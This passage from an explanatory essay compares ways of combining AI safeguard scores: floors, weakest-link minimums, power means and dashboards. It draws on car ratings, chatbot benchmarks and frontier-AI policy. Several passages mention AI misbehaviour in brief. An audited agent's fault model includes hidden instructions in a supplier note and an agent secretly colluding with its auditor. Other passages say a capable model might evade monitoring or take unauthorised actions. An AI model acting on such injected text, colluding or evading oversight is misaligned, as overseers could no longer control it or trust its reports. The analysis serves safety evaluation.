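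### Floors in car ratings

With a floor on each axis, an evaluator can reject the chatbot whose refusal training scores 0.3 and still accept one that scores 0.8 on every axis. Car buyers in Europe already rely on a rating with floors. Euro NCAP tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, and its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) sets out how it combines the results. The protocol divides safety into four stages: Safe Driving, Crash Avoidance, Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety. Within each stage, points from separate tests add up to a maximum of 100. Crash Protection, for instance, offers 40 points for frontal impacts, 35 for side impacts, 5 for rear impacts and 20 for protecting pedestrians and other people outside the car.

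Euro NCAP bases a car's star rating on its lowest stage score. Under the full thresholds, a car needs at least 80 points in every stage for five stars, 70 for four, 60 for three, 50 for two and 40 for one. A car with 95 points in each of the first three stages and 58 in Post-Crash Safety therefore gets two stars. Its weighted average would be 91, but Euro NCAP uses that average only to choose the best cars of the year. Because the scheme adds points within each stage but takes the worst result across stages, it supports adding only where the items are parts of one stage.

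Within a stage, a car can make up for a weak result in one test with good results in others, so it could score nothing for rear impacts and still have 95 points for Crash Protection. Euro NCAP limits this with further rules it calls backstops. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that a car cannot have five stars if a critical body region, such as the head or chest of a test dummy, scores zero. Another rule links two stages. A car that earns fewer than 10 of the 20 points for protecting people outside it in an impact gets none of the 20 points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

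The 2026 revision moved towards adding within the Crash Protection stage. According to Ellway and colleagues, the old score for adult occupants depended on the worst body region of either the driver or the passenger. The new one gives points for each seat separately, partly because dummies of different sizes now occupy the same seat in different tests. The previous scheme also had floors, requiring minimum scores in all four of its areas for five stars, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*.

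A floor can give a minor item a large effect on the final rating. Rescue sheets, which show emergency crews how a car is built, are worth 35 of the 100 points for Post-Crash Safety, and that stage has a weight of only 10% in the average. An otherwise perfect car that scored nothing for its rescue sheets would still average 96.5, but its 65 points in that stage would limit it to three stars. That limit is reasonable if the floor represents something every car must have, but harder to defend if the floor is high only because all four stages share the same thresholds.

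### Jumps, incentives and the level of the floor

The weakness of any floor is that a small change in a score near the threshold can change the verdict. Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so 79.879 counts as 79 and misses the fifth star, which 80 would earn. With a floor of 0.5, if the chatbot's refusal training score falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the average drops only from 0.767 to 0.763, but the verdict changes from pass to fail.

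Euro NCAP softens the jump by letting a car transfer up to 5 surplus points between neighbouring stages, except to or from Post-Crash Safety. A car with 78 points for Safe Driving and 83 for Crash Avoidance can move 2 points to Safe Driving and have at least 80 in both. There is still a jump, but at a lower score. If Crash Avoidance has 85 points, Safe Driving can pass with 75 but not with 74. Euro NCAP introduced the rule mainly to make the rating more stable, but also because technologies in neighbouring stages partly address the same crashes. The second reason suggests that a strong output filter might offset a slightly weak review team if both look for the same harmful answers, but not if they look for different ones.

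Floors also change what a developer gains from each improvement. If a scheme reports only pass or fail and the floor for refusal training is 0.50, a developer may gain a great deal by raising that score from 0.48 to 0.50 and nothing by raising it from 0.50 to 0.70. Developers then have a reason to stop just above the floor and to get there by the easiest means, which might be training the model on the test questions. Ranking the passing systems by weighted mean restores some reward for going further, much as a car with more than 80 points in a stage can still compete for best of the year. But a one-point gain raises the mean equally on any axis with the same weight, so a safeguard that barely clears its floor gets no priority over stronger ones.

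Adding floors removes much of the average's resistance to noise. Suppose a chatbot's true score is 0.53 on all three axes, the floor is 0.5, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each measurement then has a 27% chance of falling below the floor, and the chatbot has a 62% chance of failing on at least one axis. The chance of wrongly failing a chatbot rises with more axes.

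An evaluator who is more worried about passing an unsafe system can require strong evidence that each safeguard clears its floor. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the number of tests needed when none of them fails. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most η, the evaluator needs at least

log 0.05 / log(1 − η)

independent trials. That is 29 trials for a floor of 0.9, 299 for a floor of 0.99 and 2,995 for a floor of 0.999. To be 95% confident about three floors of 0.99 together, the evaluator can divide the permitted 5% error equally among them, which raises the number from 299 to 408 for each safeguard. A hundred rewordings of one attack don't count as a hundred independent trials, so the real requirement is usually larger.

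Somebody also has to choose the level of each floor. Euro NCAP is phasing in its thresholds for Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance to give manufacturers time to adapt. A car with 62 points for Safe Driving and full marks elsewhere would get five stars if rated in 2026, four in 2027 and three after that. The Car Expert notes that a rating normally stays valid for six or seven years, so buyers may compare stars earned under different floors.

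Evaluators of chatbots have even less to guide them. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* considered dozens of ways to turn a percentage of unsafe answers into a grade, but found no clear basis for absolute cut-offs because there was little evidence on how much harm a given percentage would cause. It kept one absolute limit, 0.1% for the best grade, and defined the other grades by comparison with existing open models. The reference models gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the prompts about indiscriminate weapons and 3.0% of those about sex-related crimes. The same grade therefore allowed ten times as many failures on sex-related crimes because current models did worse there, even though nobody had judged those failures less serious.

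### Chatbot benchmarks and company grades

The MLCommons test first took the minimum and later switched to adding. In version 0.5, a model's overall grade was the lowest of its seven category grades. The working group chose this rule to avoid overstating safety. Five of the 13 models received the worst overall grade. Three of those had the worst grade in every category, so the other two would have scored better under an average.

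Version 1.0 replaced this rule. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) pools all the answers from 12 categories and compares the percentage that break the rules with the percentage for a reference system. A chatbot is Good if its percentage is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's, and Poor if it is at least 3 times the reference's. It also gets a grade for each category, but a weak category no longer determines the overall grade.

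In version 1.1, MLCommons uses 1,000 prompts per category in each language, so each of the 12 categories has a weight of one-twelfth. Suppose the reference system gives violating answers to 1% of the prompts in every category. A chatbot that gives 120 violating answers about indiscriminate weapons and none about anything else has the same overall rate of 1% (120 in 12,000). Its overall grade is Good, although its weapons grade is Poor because it has 12 times as many violations there as the reference. Under version 0.5's rule, the weapons grade would have been the overall grade.

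Pooling can also hide the weights. Of the 43,090 prompts in version 0.5, 27,250 concerned hate, because the authors repeated their templates for many protected groups. Pooling the answers to all the prompts would have given hate a weight of 63% without anyone choosing it.

The top grade avoids most of the masking problem because its limit is strict. A chatbot graded Excellent may break the rules in no more than 0.1% of its answers, or 12 in 12,000. Even if all 12 fell into one category, the chatbot would have failed on only 1.2% of the prompts there. But none of the 15 systems reached that grade in the published results for version 1.0, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

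The axes in this benchmark are kinds of harm, not safeguards, and the test covers the whole product, including any filter. In the published results, two Mistral models were each rated Fair without output moderation and Good with it. MLCommons measured the combined effect of model and filter by counting the harmful answers in the final output, so it didn't need to score the two separately and choose a formula to combine them.

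No such count is available for a company's safety practices as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies in six areas, using American letter grades, and averaged the experts' assessments. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, although it received only a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for preventing catastrophe from very advanced systems. The plain average of its six letter grades would be 2.55. The experts chose how to weight the evidence, and their individual grades are confidential, so the index lacks the visible weights that are one of the main attractions of adding.

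A letter-grade threshold can also magnify a small difference. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, which is 0.02 below the value of a C+. A floor on existential safety would have changed the results much more. The Future of Life Institute gave three companies a failing grade overall, but six of the nine failed on existential safety, including Meta, which came fourth overall.

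## The case for taking the minimum

If a chatbot's refusal training has fallen to 0.09 while its filter and human review still score 0.9 each, the mean is 0.63, the product is 0.07 and the minimum is 0.09. Which of these is right depends on how attackers behave. If each safeguard is the only defence against one kind of attack, the mean is right for attackers who pick a method at random, and the product is right for attackers who try all three, provided the safeguards fail independently. The minimum is right if every attacker knows which safeguard is weakest and attacks it, because only 9% of them are stopped.

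Taking the minimum makes sense when an attacker knows which axis is weakest, can choose to attack it, and needs to succeed only there to cause the harm. Overall protection is then no better than the protection on that axis.

The chance that all the safeguards hold is never higher than the chance that the weakest one holds, but it can be well below it. The minimum is therefore an upper limit on that chance, and the bounded sum is a lower limit. With three scores of 0.9, the chance that all three safeguards hold is between 0.7 and 0.9.

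Attackers can also try more than once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its most capable released model, describes a test in which automated attackers adapt their requests over several turns. If the attackers get n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. A model that withstands 99% of attempts would withstand 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time.

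### The lowest stretch of sea wall

The weakest-link formula comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whoever provides them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available to a community is the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available is the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest. In a correction to one of the diagrams, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as

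X = min xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the contribution of person i and X is the amount that everyone gets.

The standard example is a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. If the walls are 3, 3 and 1 metres high, the island is safe from tides of up to 1 metre. Raising a 3-metre wall to 4 metres does not make the island any safer.

The weakest-link rule can apply without an adversary, as when the tide comes over the lowest stretch of a sea wall. The minimum is exact here because the same tide reaches every stretch at once, and each stretch is either high enough or not. Safeguards fit this pattern if each one stops every attacker up to some level of skill and nobody above it. If refusal training stops only amateurs while the other safeguards stop professionals, the system as a whole stops only amateurs. If a score of 0.9 instead means "stops nine attempts in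 ten", it measures how often a safeguard works rather than the skill level it can stop, so the minimum of such scores gives only an upper limit on the system's safety.

### Redundant safeguards and accidents

The weakest-link argument fails when safeguards are redundant, because beating the weakest one is then not enough to cause harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of defence against people who want Astra's help with cyberattacks, including the model's own refusals and separate classifiers. In one set of tests using prompts designed to defeat those refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. Suppose OpenAI added a classifier that caught 70% of the harmful answers that got past the refusals. The share of requests that produced harm would fall from 8.5% to about 2.6%. But the minimum of the two scores would fall from 0.915 to 0.70, so an evaluator who used it would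 report that the extra layer had made the system less safe.

According to the same document, Astra could cause severe cyber harm in two ways. A malicious person could use it for an attack, or the model could take unauthorised actions without any malicious user. Refusing harmful requests does little about the second danger. It therefore makes sense to take the minimum across these two routes, but not across the layers that guard one route. Euro NCAP calculates its star ratings in the same way, adding points within each stage and using the lowest stage to set the rating.

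For accidents, the minimum is usually too pessimistic, because people who ask for something harmful without trying to get around the safeguards don't concentrate on the weakest one. If their requests divide equally among the chatbot's three safeguards, the chatbot still stops 63% of them after the collapse, so a score of 9% would be far too low for ordinary use. That can change quickly if somebody publishes a phrasing that defeats refusal training, because attackers then don't need to find the weakness themselves.

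### Gates in frontier AI policy

Frontier AI developers already use a rule related to the minimum when they decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind of capability has a High threshold and a Critical threshold.

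Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High capability in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before outside release. High capability in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model's own unauthorised behaviour before large-scale internal use. High capability in self-improvement requires only security controls. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development, and the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard. One category is enough to trigger these restrictions, regardless of the model's levels in the other two.

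In September 2026, OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. If these levels were scored as 2, 1 and 0, they would average 1, which is High. An averaging rule would have treated Astra as a High model, even though its lower self-improvement level doesn't make its cyber capabilities less dangerous.

The gate slowed Astra's release but did not prevent it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical. OpenAI then delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

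It was less clear in advance what counts as sufficient. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the 2025 version did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework as models approached those thresholds. OpenAI's September documents on Astra still used the 2025 definition of Critical cyber capability.

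The gate applies to a model's capability. A Critical rating describes what the model could do with the right tools and access, not how well its refusal training or monitoring works. Because a higher rating means more danger, the gate uses the highest rating, whereas a minimum rule for safeguards would use the lowest score. The gate sets the standard of protection, but people still have to judge whether the safeguards together meet it. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The framework is therefore a precedent for not averaging across different kinds of danger, but it doesn't show that the minimum is the right way to combine safeguards.

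Even for capabilities, evaluators who look only at the highest reading can miss a danger that comes from two capabilities together. According to the framework, a model with High cyber capability that can also act alone over long periods might get around OpenAI's monitoring, which would weaken the company's control of every other risk.

A gate also depends on accurate measurement. On a multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct answers, because a model trained to refuse may refuse questions it could answer correctly, and the score rose to 90%. With that adjustment, Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests for High biological capability, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

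### The 64-profile comparison

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, tested the minimum against other rules in a mathematical model of audits. Their subject is the independence of an audit of an AI agent, which they grade from 0 to 3 on three axes:

- Principal independence depends on who controls the auditor. An agent's operators reviewing their own work get 0, and an auditor whom a regulator appoints and pays gets 3.
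- Substrate independence depends on the technical components that auditor and audited agent share. An auditor running on the same model and tools as the agent gets 0.
- Evidence independence depends on who could have altered the records without detection. The agent's own account gets 0, ordinary logs from its provider get 1, and records produced inside verified, tamper-resistant computing environments get 3.

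The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 if it uses the agent's own model and self-reported logs. The weakest-link argument for this rule is that an adversary who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weakness. A captured auditor will sign anything, an auditor that shares the agent's model tends to miss what the agent misses, and altered records can support any story.

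To compare rules, the authors needed a measure of how much an audit achieves. They considered an agent that checks invoices and four faults it might miss. A supplier's note could contain hidden instructions that stop the agent from raising an alarm, a duplicate invoice could name a different payee, an operator could rewrite the logs, or the agent could secretly cooperate with an auditing agent. The chance that the audit finds and reports a missed fault is

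chance of reporting × chance of catching × evidence,

where the evidence term is 1 if the records are good enough to reveal that fault and 0 if they are not. The grades set the three factors as follows.

| Grade | Chance of reporting (principal) | Chance of catching (substrate) | Faults the records can reveal (evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.9% | None |
| 1 | 60% | 29.0% | Two of four |
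| 2 | 90% | 50.9% | All four |
| 3 | 100% | 85.9% | All four |

The two exceptions are that an auditor with substrate grade 3 always catches the duplicate invoice and that records with evidence grade 2 or higher always expose rewritten logs.

An internal team that uses the agent's own model family and the provider's logs has grades of 1, 0 and 1. It finds and reports 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%, of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices, and none of the other two faults. Its average is therefore 3.0% if all four faults are equally common, but its worst case is zero, because somebody who chooses the fault can pick one of the two it never reports.

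Three axes with four grades each give 64 possible profiles. Each profile received a score under five rules: the minimum, the mean, the product, a weighted sum that gives principal independence half the weight, and a deliberately severe rule that gives 1 for top grades on all three axes and 0 otherwise.

The minimum, the mean and the product ranked the profiles almost equally well against worst-case assurance, with rank correlations of 0.69, 0.68 and 0.71 (1 is a perfect match). The differences were larger against average assurance, where the correlations were 0.86 for the minimum, 0.78 for the mean and 0.88 for the product. The rules differed far more in how often they gave a profile too much or too little credit, once the rules and worst-case assurance were put on a common scale from 0 to 1.

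| Rule | Overstates assurance | Understates assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 26.6% of profiles | 23.4% |
| Mean | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Weighted sum | 90.6% | Not reported |
| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Top grades only | 0% | 35.9% |

The median overstatement was zero for the minimum and 0.33 for the mean, a third of the whole scale. The mean overstates because it gives credit to audits with a zero on one axis, and in this model those audits achieve almost nothing against an adversary. But rarely overstating isn't enough to recommend a rule, since the severe rule never overstates and is nearly useless. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this, and prefer the minimum because it understates less often than the other cautious rules, because it identifies the weakest axis in terms readers already know, and because of the weakest-link argument.

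These results follow from numbers the authors chose, not from measurements of real audits. The authors say that the percentages should not be read as detection rates for actual systems. Their measure of assurance is itself a product of three factors, which may favour the product rule, and it is zero if any factor is zero. The model therefore assumes that all three axes are needed, which an evaluator of safeguards would have to establish. It gives no guidance on redundant safeguards.

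The model's formula also shows that much of the overstatement comes from the meaning of evidence grade 1, not from the choice between the minimum and the product. The minimum overstates 17 of the 64 profiles, and the product overstates 10 of those 17 and no others. Nine of those ten have evidence grade 1 and at least 1 on the other axes. Both rules score these nine above zero, although two of the four faults leave no usable record and the worst case is zero.

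The authors tested whether their results held under different assumptions. When they let the share of misses common to auditor and agent vary between faults, the minimum overstated assurance in 31.1% of cases and the product in 28.5%, while the mean stayed at 92.0%. A larger effect came from changing the base model's assumption that operators who review their own work never report a fault. If they report one fault in five, the mean's correlation with worst-case assurance stays at 0.68, but the minimum's falls to 0.58. The near-tie in ranking between the mean and the minimum therefore depends on this assumption about the bottom grade.

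### Axes above the lowest

Taking the minimum gives systems with the same lowest grade the same score, even when their other grades differ greatly. In the audit model, which lists grades in the order principal, substrate, evidence, profiles (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 3) both get grade 1, but their worst-case assurance is 0% and 51.6% respectively. Profile (2, 2, 2) gets grade 2, although its worst-case assurance of 45.8% is lower than that of (1, 3, 3).

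Such reversals are uncommon in the model. Of the 1,158 pairs of profiles with different grades, the higher-graded profile has better worst-case assurance in 70.5%, the same in 24.2% and worse in 5.4%. The overall grade therefore ranks profiles reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of how much an audit achieves, since worst-case assurance ranges from 0% to 51.6% among the 19 profiles with grade 1.

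The minimum is also a poor guide to which axis to improve next when several tie for lowest. From (1, 1, 1), raising evidence to 3 adds 17.4 points of worst-case assurance, while raising principal or substrate to 3 adds none. The minimum stays at 1 in all three cases, so a developer who looks only at the minimum would see no reason to choose evidence.

Chatbots with scores of (0.09, 0.9, 0.9) and (0.09, 0.1, 0.1) have the same minimum too. If attackers always choose the weakest safeguard, the two are equally exposed today. But repairing refusal training would raise the minimum to 0.9 in the first chatbot and only to 0.1 in the second. Breaking ties by the second-lowest score would rank the first chatbot higher. It wouldn't correct the order of (1, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2), because their lowest grades differ.

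### Comparable grades

Taking the lowest of several grades makes sense only if a grade means the same thing on every axis. In the audit profile (1, 2, 3), principal independence has the lowest grade but isn't the weakest factor in the model. Its factor is 60%, while the substrate grade of 2 corresponds to a catch rate of 50.9%.

When systems are ranked by their minimum score, changing the scale for one safeguard can change the ranking. Suppose system A scores 0.5 on refusal training and 0.6 on human review, and system B scores 0.8 and 0.4. A has the higher minimum, 0.5 against 0.4. If the evaluator then doubles the hours of resistance needed for full marks on refusal training, those scores halve, to 0.25 for A and 0.4 for B. B now has the higher minimum, though neither system has changed. Multiplying the scores ranks B first both before and after the change.

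If grades are comparable across safeguards, an evaluator can use the minimum even when they know only that grade 3 is better than grade 2, not by how much. Replacing every score with its square, for example, leaves the ranking by minimum unchanged, but it can change the ranking by mean. The mean ranks (0.65, 0.65) above (0.9, 0.3) before squaring, but below it afterwards, with 0.42 against 0.45.

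Evaluators can make grades comparable by defining them by the attacker that a safeguard withstands. Grade 1 might mean a casual user, grade 2 a skilled person with a week to spare, and grade 3 a well-funded team. The minimum is then the strongest attacker that every safeguard withstands. Ghanem and Al-Bander interpret their grades this way, but they acknowledge that the scoring rubric must make grades equivalent across axes and that they have not proved it does. For AI safeguards, evaluators would need to test every axis against the same kinds of attacker, which a refusal test with automated prompts and a staffing review of the human team don't do.

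### Noisy scores

Measurement error makes the minimum too low on average, even if each score is right on average. For example, three safeguards might each have a true score of 0.8, with a test that reads each as 0.75 or 0.85 with equal probability. The measured minimum is 0.85 only if all three readings are 0.85, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is 0.75. The measured minimum therefore averages 0.7625, although the true minimum is 0.8. The mean of the three readings has no such bias.

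If measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured minimum of three equal safeguards is on average 0.042 too low, and the minimum of ten is 0.077 too low. A developer who divides the same protection into more axes will therefore tend to get a lower combined score only because of noise.

Underestimating the minimum can distort comparisons between systems, because the bias is large when several safeguards have similar scores and almost disappears when one is clearly the weakest. With the same errors, a system with true scores of 0.80 on all three axes has an average measured minimum of 0.758, while one with true scores of 0.77, 0.95 and 0.95 averages 0.770. The evaluator would on average rank the second system higher, although its true minimum is lower.

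Noise can also hide the early stages of a partial collapse. If all three safeguards start at 0.9 and refusal training falls to 0.85, the true minimum falls by 0.05, but the measured minimum falls on average by about half as much, from 0.858 to 0.834. This is because another safeguard often had the lowest reading before the change and may still have it afterwards. A fall to 0.09 would be obvious despite the noise.

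More testing reduces the problem. If the errors come from the limited number of test requests, using four times as many for each safeguard halves both the standard deviation and the bias. Retesting only the safeguard with the lowest score takes fewer requests, but its score will tend to rise even if nobody has repaired it, because it was probably the lowest partly through bad luck. An evaluator who does this should therefore use only the new result, rather than averaging it with the first, and should not count the rise as an improvement.

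## The case for an adjustable rule, or for no single score

Multiplying, averaging and taking the minimum each fix in advance how far a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one. Some statisticians prefer a formula that lets the evaluator decide this. Others publish the separate scores and refuse to combine them.

### Power means

The usual adjustable formula is the power mean. For scores s₁, …, sₙ and an exponent p, it is

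M = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

The power mean equals the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p goes to negative infinity. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the power mean is defined there as the geometric mean. The table applies the formula to the chatbot after its refusal training has fallen to 0.09, with the filter and human review still at 0.9. The last column shows how many points of human review would offset each point of refusal training lost, when the changes are small.

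| Exponent | Overall score | Points of review per point of refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.42 | 10 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.23 | 100 |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1,000 |
| Towards −∞ (minimum) | 0.09 | No amount is enough |

The exchange rate in the last column is (0.9/0.09)^(1−p). An evaluator who doesn't know what exponent p to choose may well have an opinion about the exchange rate, and can calculate p from that.

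Economists use the same formula, usually with weights, to describe how easily a firm can replace workers with machines. They call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. The elasticity is 1/(1 − p), so it is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean, one-half for the harmonic mean and zero for the minimum. It is the same for every pair of inputs at every level, which limits how the formula can combine safeguards. An evaluator might want to let the filter and human review make up for each other freely, because both inspect finished answers, but let neither make up for refusal training. No single exponent allows this, so the evaluator would have to combine the filter and review first, with a high exponent, and then combine the result with refusal training using a lower one.

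With any exponent of 0 or below, a zero on one axis makes the total zero, but with an exponent of 0.5 the chatbot would still score 0.40 after losing its refusal training completely. As with the geometric mean, one collapsed safeguard lowers the other power means less as more axes are added. With an exponent of −1, the total is 0.23 when one of three safeguards has collapsed and 0.47 when one of ten has.

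### Choosing the exponent

The choice of method can change which system ranks first. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 ways of combining scores, using ten invented countries and five measures of wellbeing. Country A ranks first by the arithmetic mean (0.86) and country B third (0.83), but by the minimum B ranks first (0.65) and A second (0.60).

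One answer is to match the exponent to the use. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) does this for AI-written answers. An AI judge splits each answer into statements and grades them, and a power mean combines the grades. The user sets the strictness, which determines the exponent, from −8, intended for fields such as medicine, to 12.25, intended for casual chatbots. Meshkov compared the results with human ratings on three sets of just under 200 texts each. The plain mean did best for the relevance of news summaries, and an exponent of 10 did best for their faithfulness to the source. But the differences were small. On faithfulness, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.642 at the strictest setting tested to 0.667 at the most lenient. None of the three sets came from a safety-critical field, so whether strict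 settings work better there remains untested. For safeguards that are all needed, an exponent of 10 would be far too lenient, since the collapsed chatbot would still score 0.86.

Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024), in *A new class of composite indicators*, note that the exponent p can also be read as 1 minus the decision-maker's relative risk aversion, a standard measure in economics. Someone indifferent to risk would use the arithmetic mean, and someone with a risk aversion of 2 would use the harmonic mean. On this reading the exponent is a preference, but an evaluator with records of how often harm got through could instead try to estimate it from data.

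Several researchers have tried to avoid choosing a single rule. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked at scores for ten mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had an arithmetic mean of 58% (exponent 1), a geometric mean of 16% (exponent 0) and a harmonic mean of 0% (exponent −1). Fourati proposed averaging the results over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gave 24%.

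The 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored 0 on storing long-term memories, so its true geometric mean is 0, but Fourati replaced zeros with 10⁻⁶ to keep the formula working. Meshkov's replacement value, 10⁻⁹, would have cut the 16% to about 8%.

Averaging over exponents also replaces the choice of an exponent with the choice of a range. For the collapsed chatbot, the average over exponents from −1 to 1 is 0.42, the same as the geometric mean (exponent 0) in the middle of that range. Mariani and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for the exponent whose ranking of 189 countries on the Human Development Index differed least from the rankings under other exponents. They got 0 when they tried exponents from −5 to 5, and 2 when they tried −1 to 5. Both are the midpoints of their ranges, as they acknowledge one should expect.

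A more modest approach is to report the score at two exponents. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI models, calculates both an arithmetic and a geometric mean, and treats a large gap between them as a sign that high scores are making up for low ones. The chatbot's two means are equal when all its safeguards score 0.9, and 0.21 apart after the collapse. A reader could tell from the gap that the safeguards are badly out of balance, but not which one to repair.

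### A penalty for imbalance, and weights by rank

The Mazziotta-Pareto index starts from the arithmetic mean and subtracts a penalty for uneven scores. If M is the mean and S the standard deviation of one system's scores, the index is

M − S²/M.

Mazziotta and Pareto (2018), in *Measuring Well-Being Over Time*, intend an adjusted version of it for components that all have to be in balance.

Ordered weighted averaging, which Ronald Yager introduced in 1988, attaches the weights to ranks instead of to particular axes. The evaluator sorts the scores from highest to lowest, b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … ≥ bₙ, and calculates

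v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + … + vₙbₙ,

where the weights v₁, …, vₙ add up to 1. Equal weights give the arithmetic mean, and putting all the weight on bₙ gives the minimum. One rule that da Silva Vieira and colleagues tested, the average of the mean and the minimum, belongs to this family. With three axes, its weights are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

| Refusal training | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Mazziotta-Pareto | Ordered average (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) |
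|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Mazziotta-Pareto index gives a slightly lower score than the geometric mean until the value for refusal training falls to about 0.06. Below that, it gives a higher score, and it never reaches zero in this example. *An Italian Gender Equality Index* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a penalised arithmetic mean, which exceeded the score based on geometric means in fewer than a third of cases.

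The penalty depends on where the scale starts. Grading safeguards from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1 would shrink the penalty for the collapsed chatbot from 0.23 to 0.09. The penalty can also make the index fall when a safeguard improves. If two safeguards score 0.1 and a developer raises the third from 0.4 to 0.8, the index falls from 0.10 to 0.01 because the scores have become less even. Mariani and colleagues prove only that the index does not fall when every score rises by the same amount. That is a poor guarantee for a safety score, since developers usually repair one safeguard at a time.

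The ordered average never falls when a safeguard improves. While refusal training has the lowest score, any drop in that score lowers the combined score by two-thirds as much, whether refusal training is at 0.8 or 0.1. The rule therefore has no steep section near zero where small grading errors matter a great deal. Unlike an ordinary weight, which is tied to one safeguard, the two-thirds weight always applies to the weakest, so a system with scores of (1, 1, 0) gets only 0.33, whichever safeguard is missing. However, the evaluator can no longer treat refusal training as more important than human review.

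### Publishing the profile

The best argument against a total is that systems with the same total can need different action. For example, scores of (0.9, 0.9, 0.09) and (0.63, 0.63, 0.63) have the same mean. The developer of the first system should find out what is defeating the third safeguard, and perhaps withdraw the product until it is fixed. The developer of the second should improve three mediocre safeguards. Using a different rule only changes which systems share a total, as the ties under the minimum showed.

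The United Nations recently faced this choice. In May 2026, a UN expert group proposed a dashboard of indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP) (*Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators*, 2026). Bizikova and Adhikari report that the group could not agree on a headline figure. They also report that the main worry about omitting one is that policymakers may keep relying on GDP, which owes its influence to being one simple number, if nothing equally clear competes with it. Similarly, readers of a safety profile who want one number may average the axes themselves or choose a model by its capability ranking.

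A decision to deploy also needs a rule. Suppose a committee that sees only profiles approves a chatbot with scores of (0.9, 0.9, 0.45) and rejects one with (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). Its decisions fit the arithmetic mean, which is 0.75 for the first and 0.70 for the second, but not the minimum. The committee has made a trade-off without writing it down, so nobody can check whether it makes the same one next month.

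That reply shows that the committee needs a rule, but the rule need not produce a number. The committee can set a minimum for each axis and pass or fail a system without computing a total. It is harder to rank systems this way. Without trade-offs, one system clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every axis. If scores on different axes were unrelated, this test would settle one pair in four with three axes, but only one pair in 512 with ten. It would be little help to a regulator choosing which of 20 products to inspect first.

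### A dashboard with a switch

As a compromise, Emmerson and colleagues offer a dashboard that shows the separate scores and lets readers choose how to combine them. It covers the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts first: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Each score is therefore for a kind of harm, as in the MLCommons test, rather than for a safeguard. The September 2026 version tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

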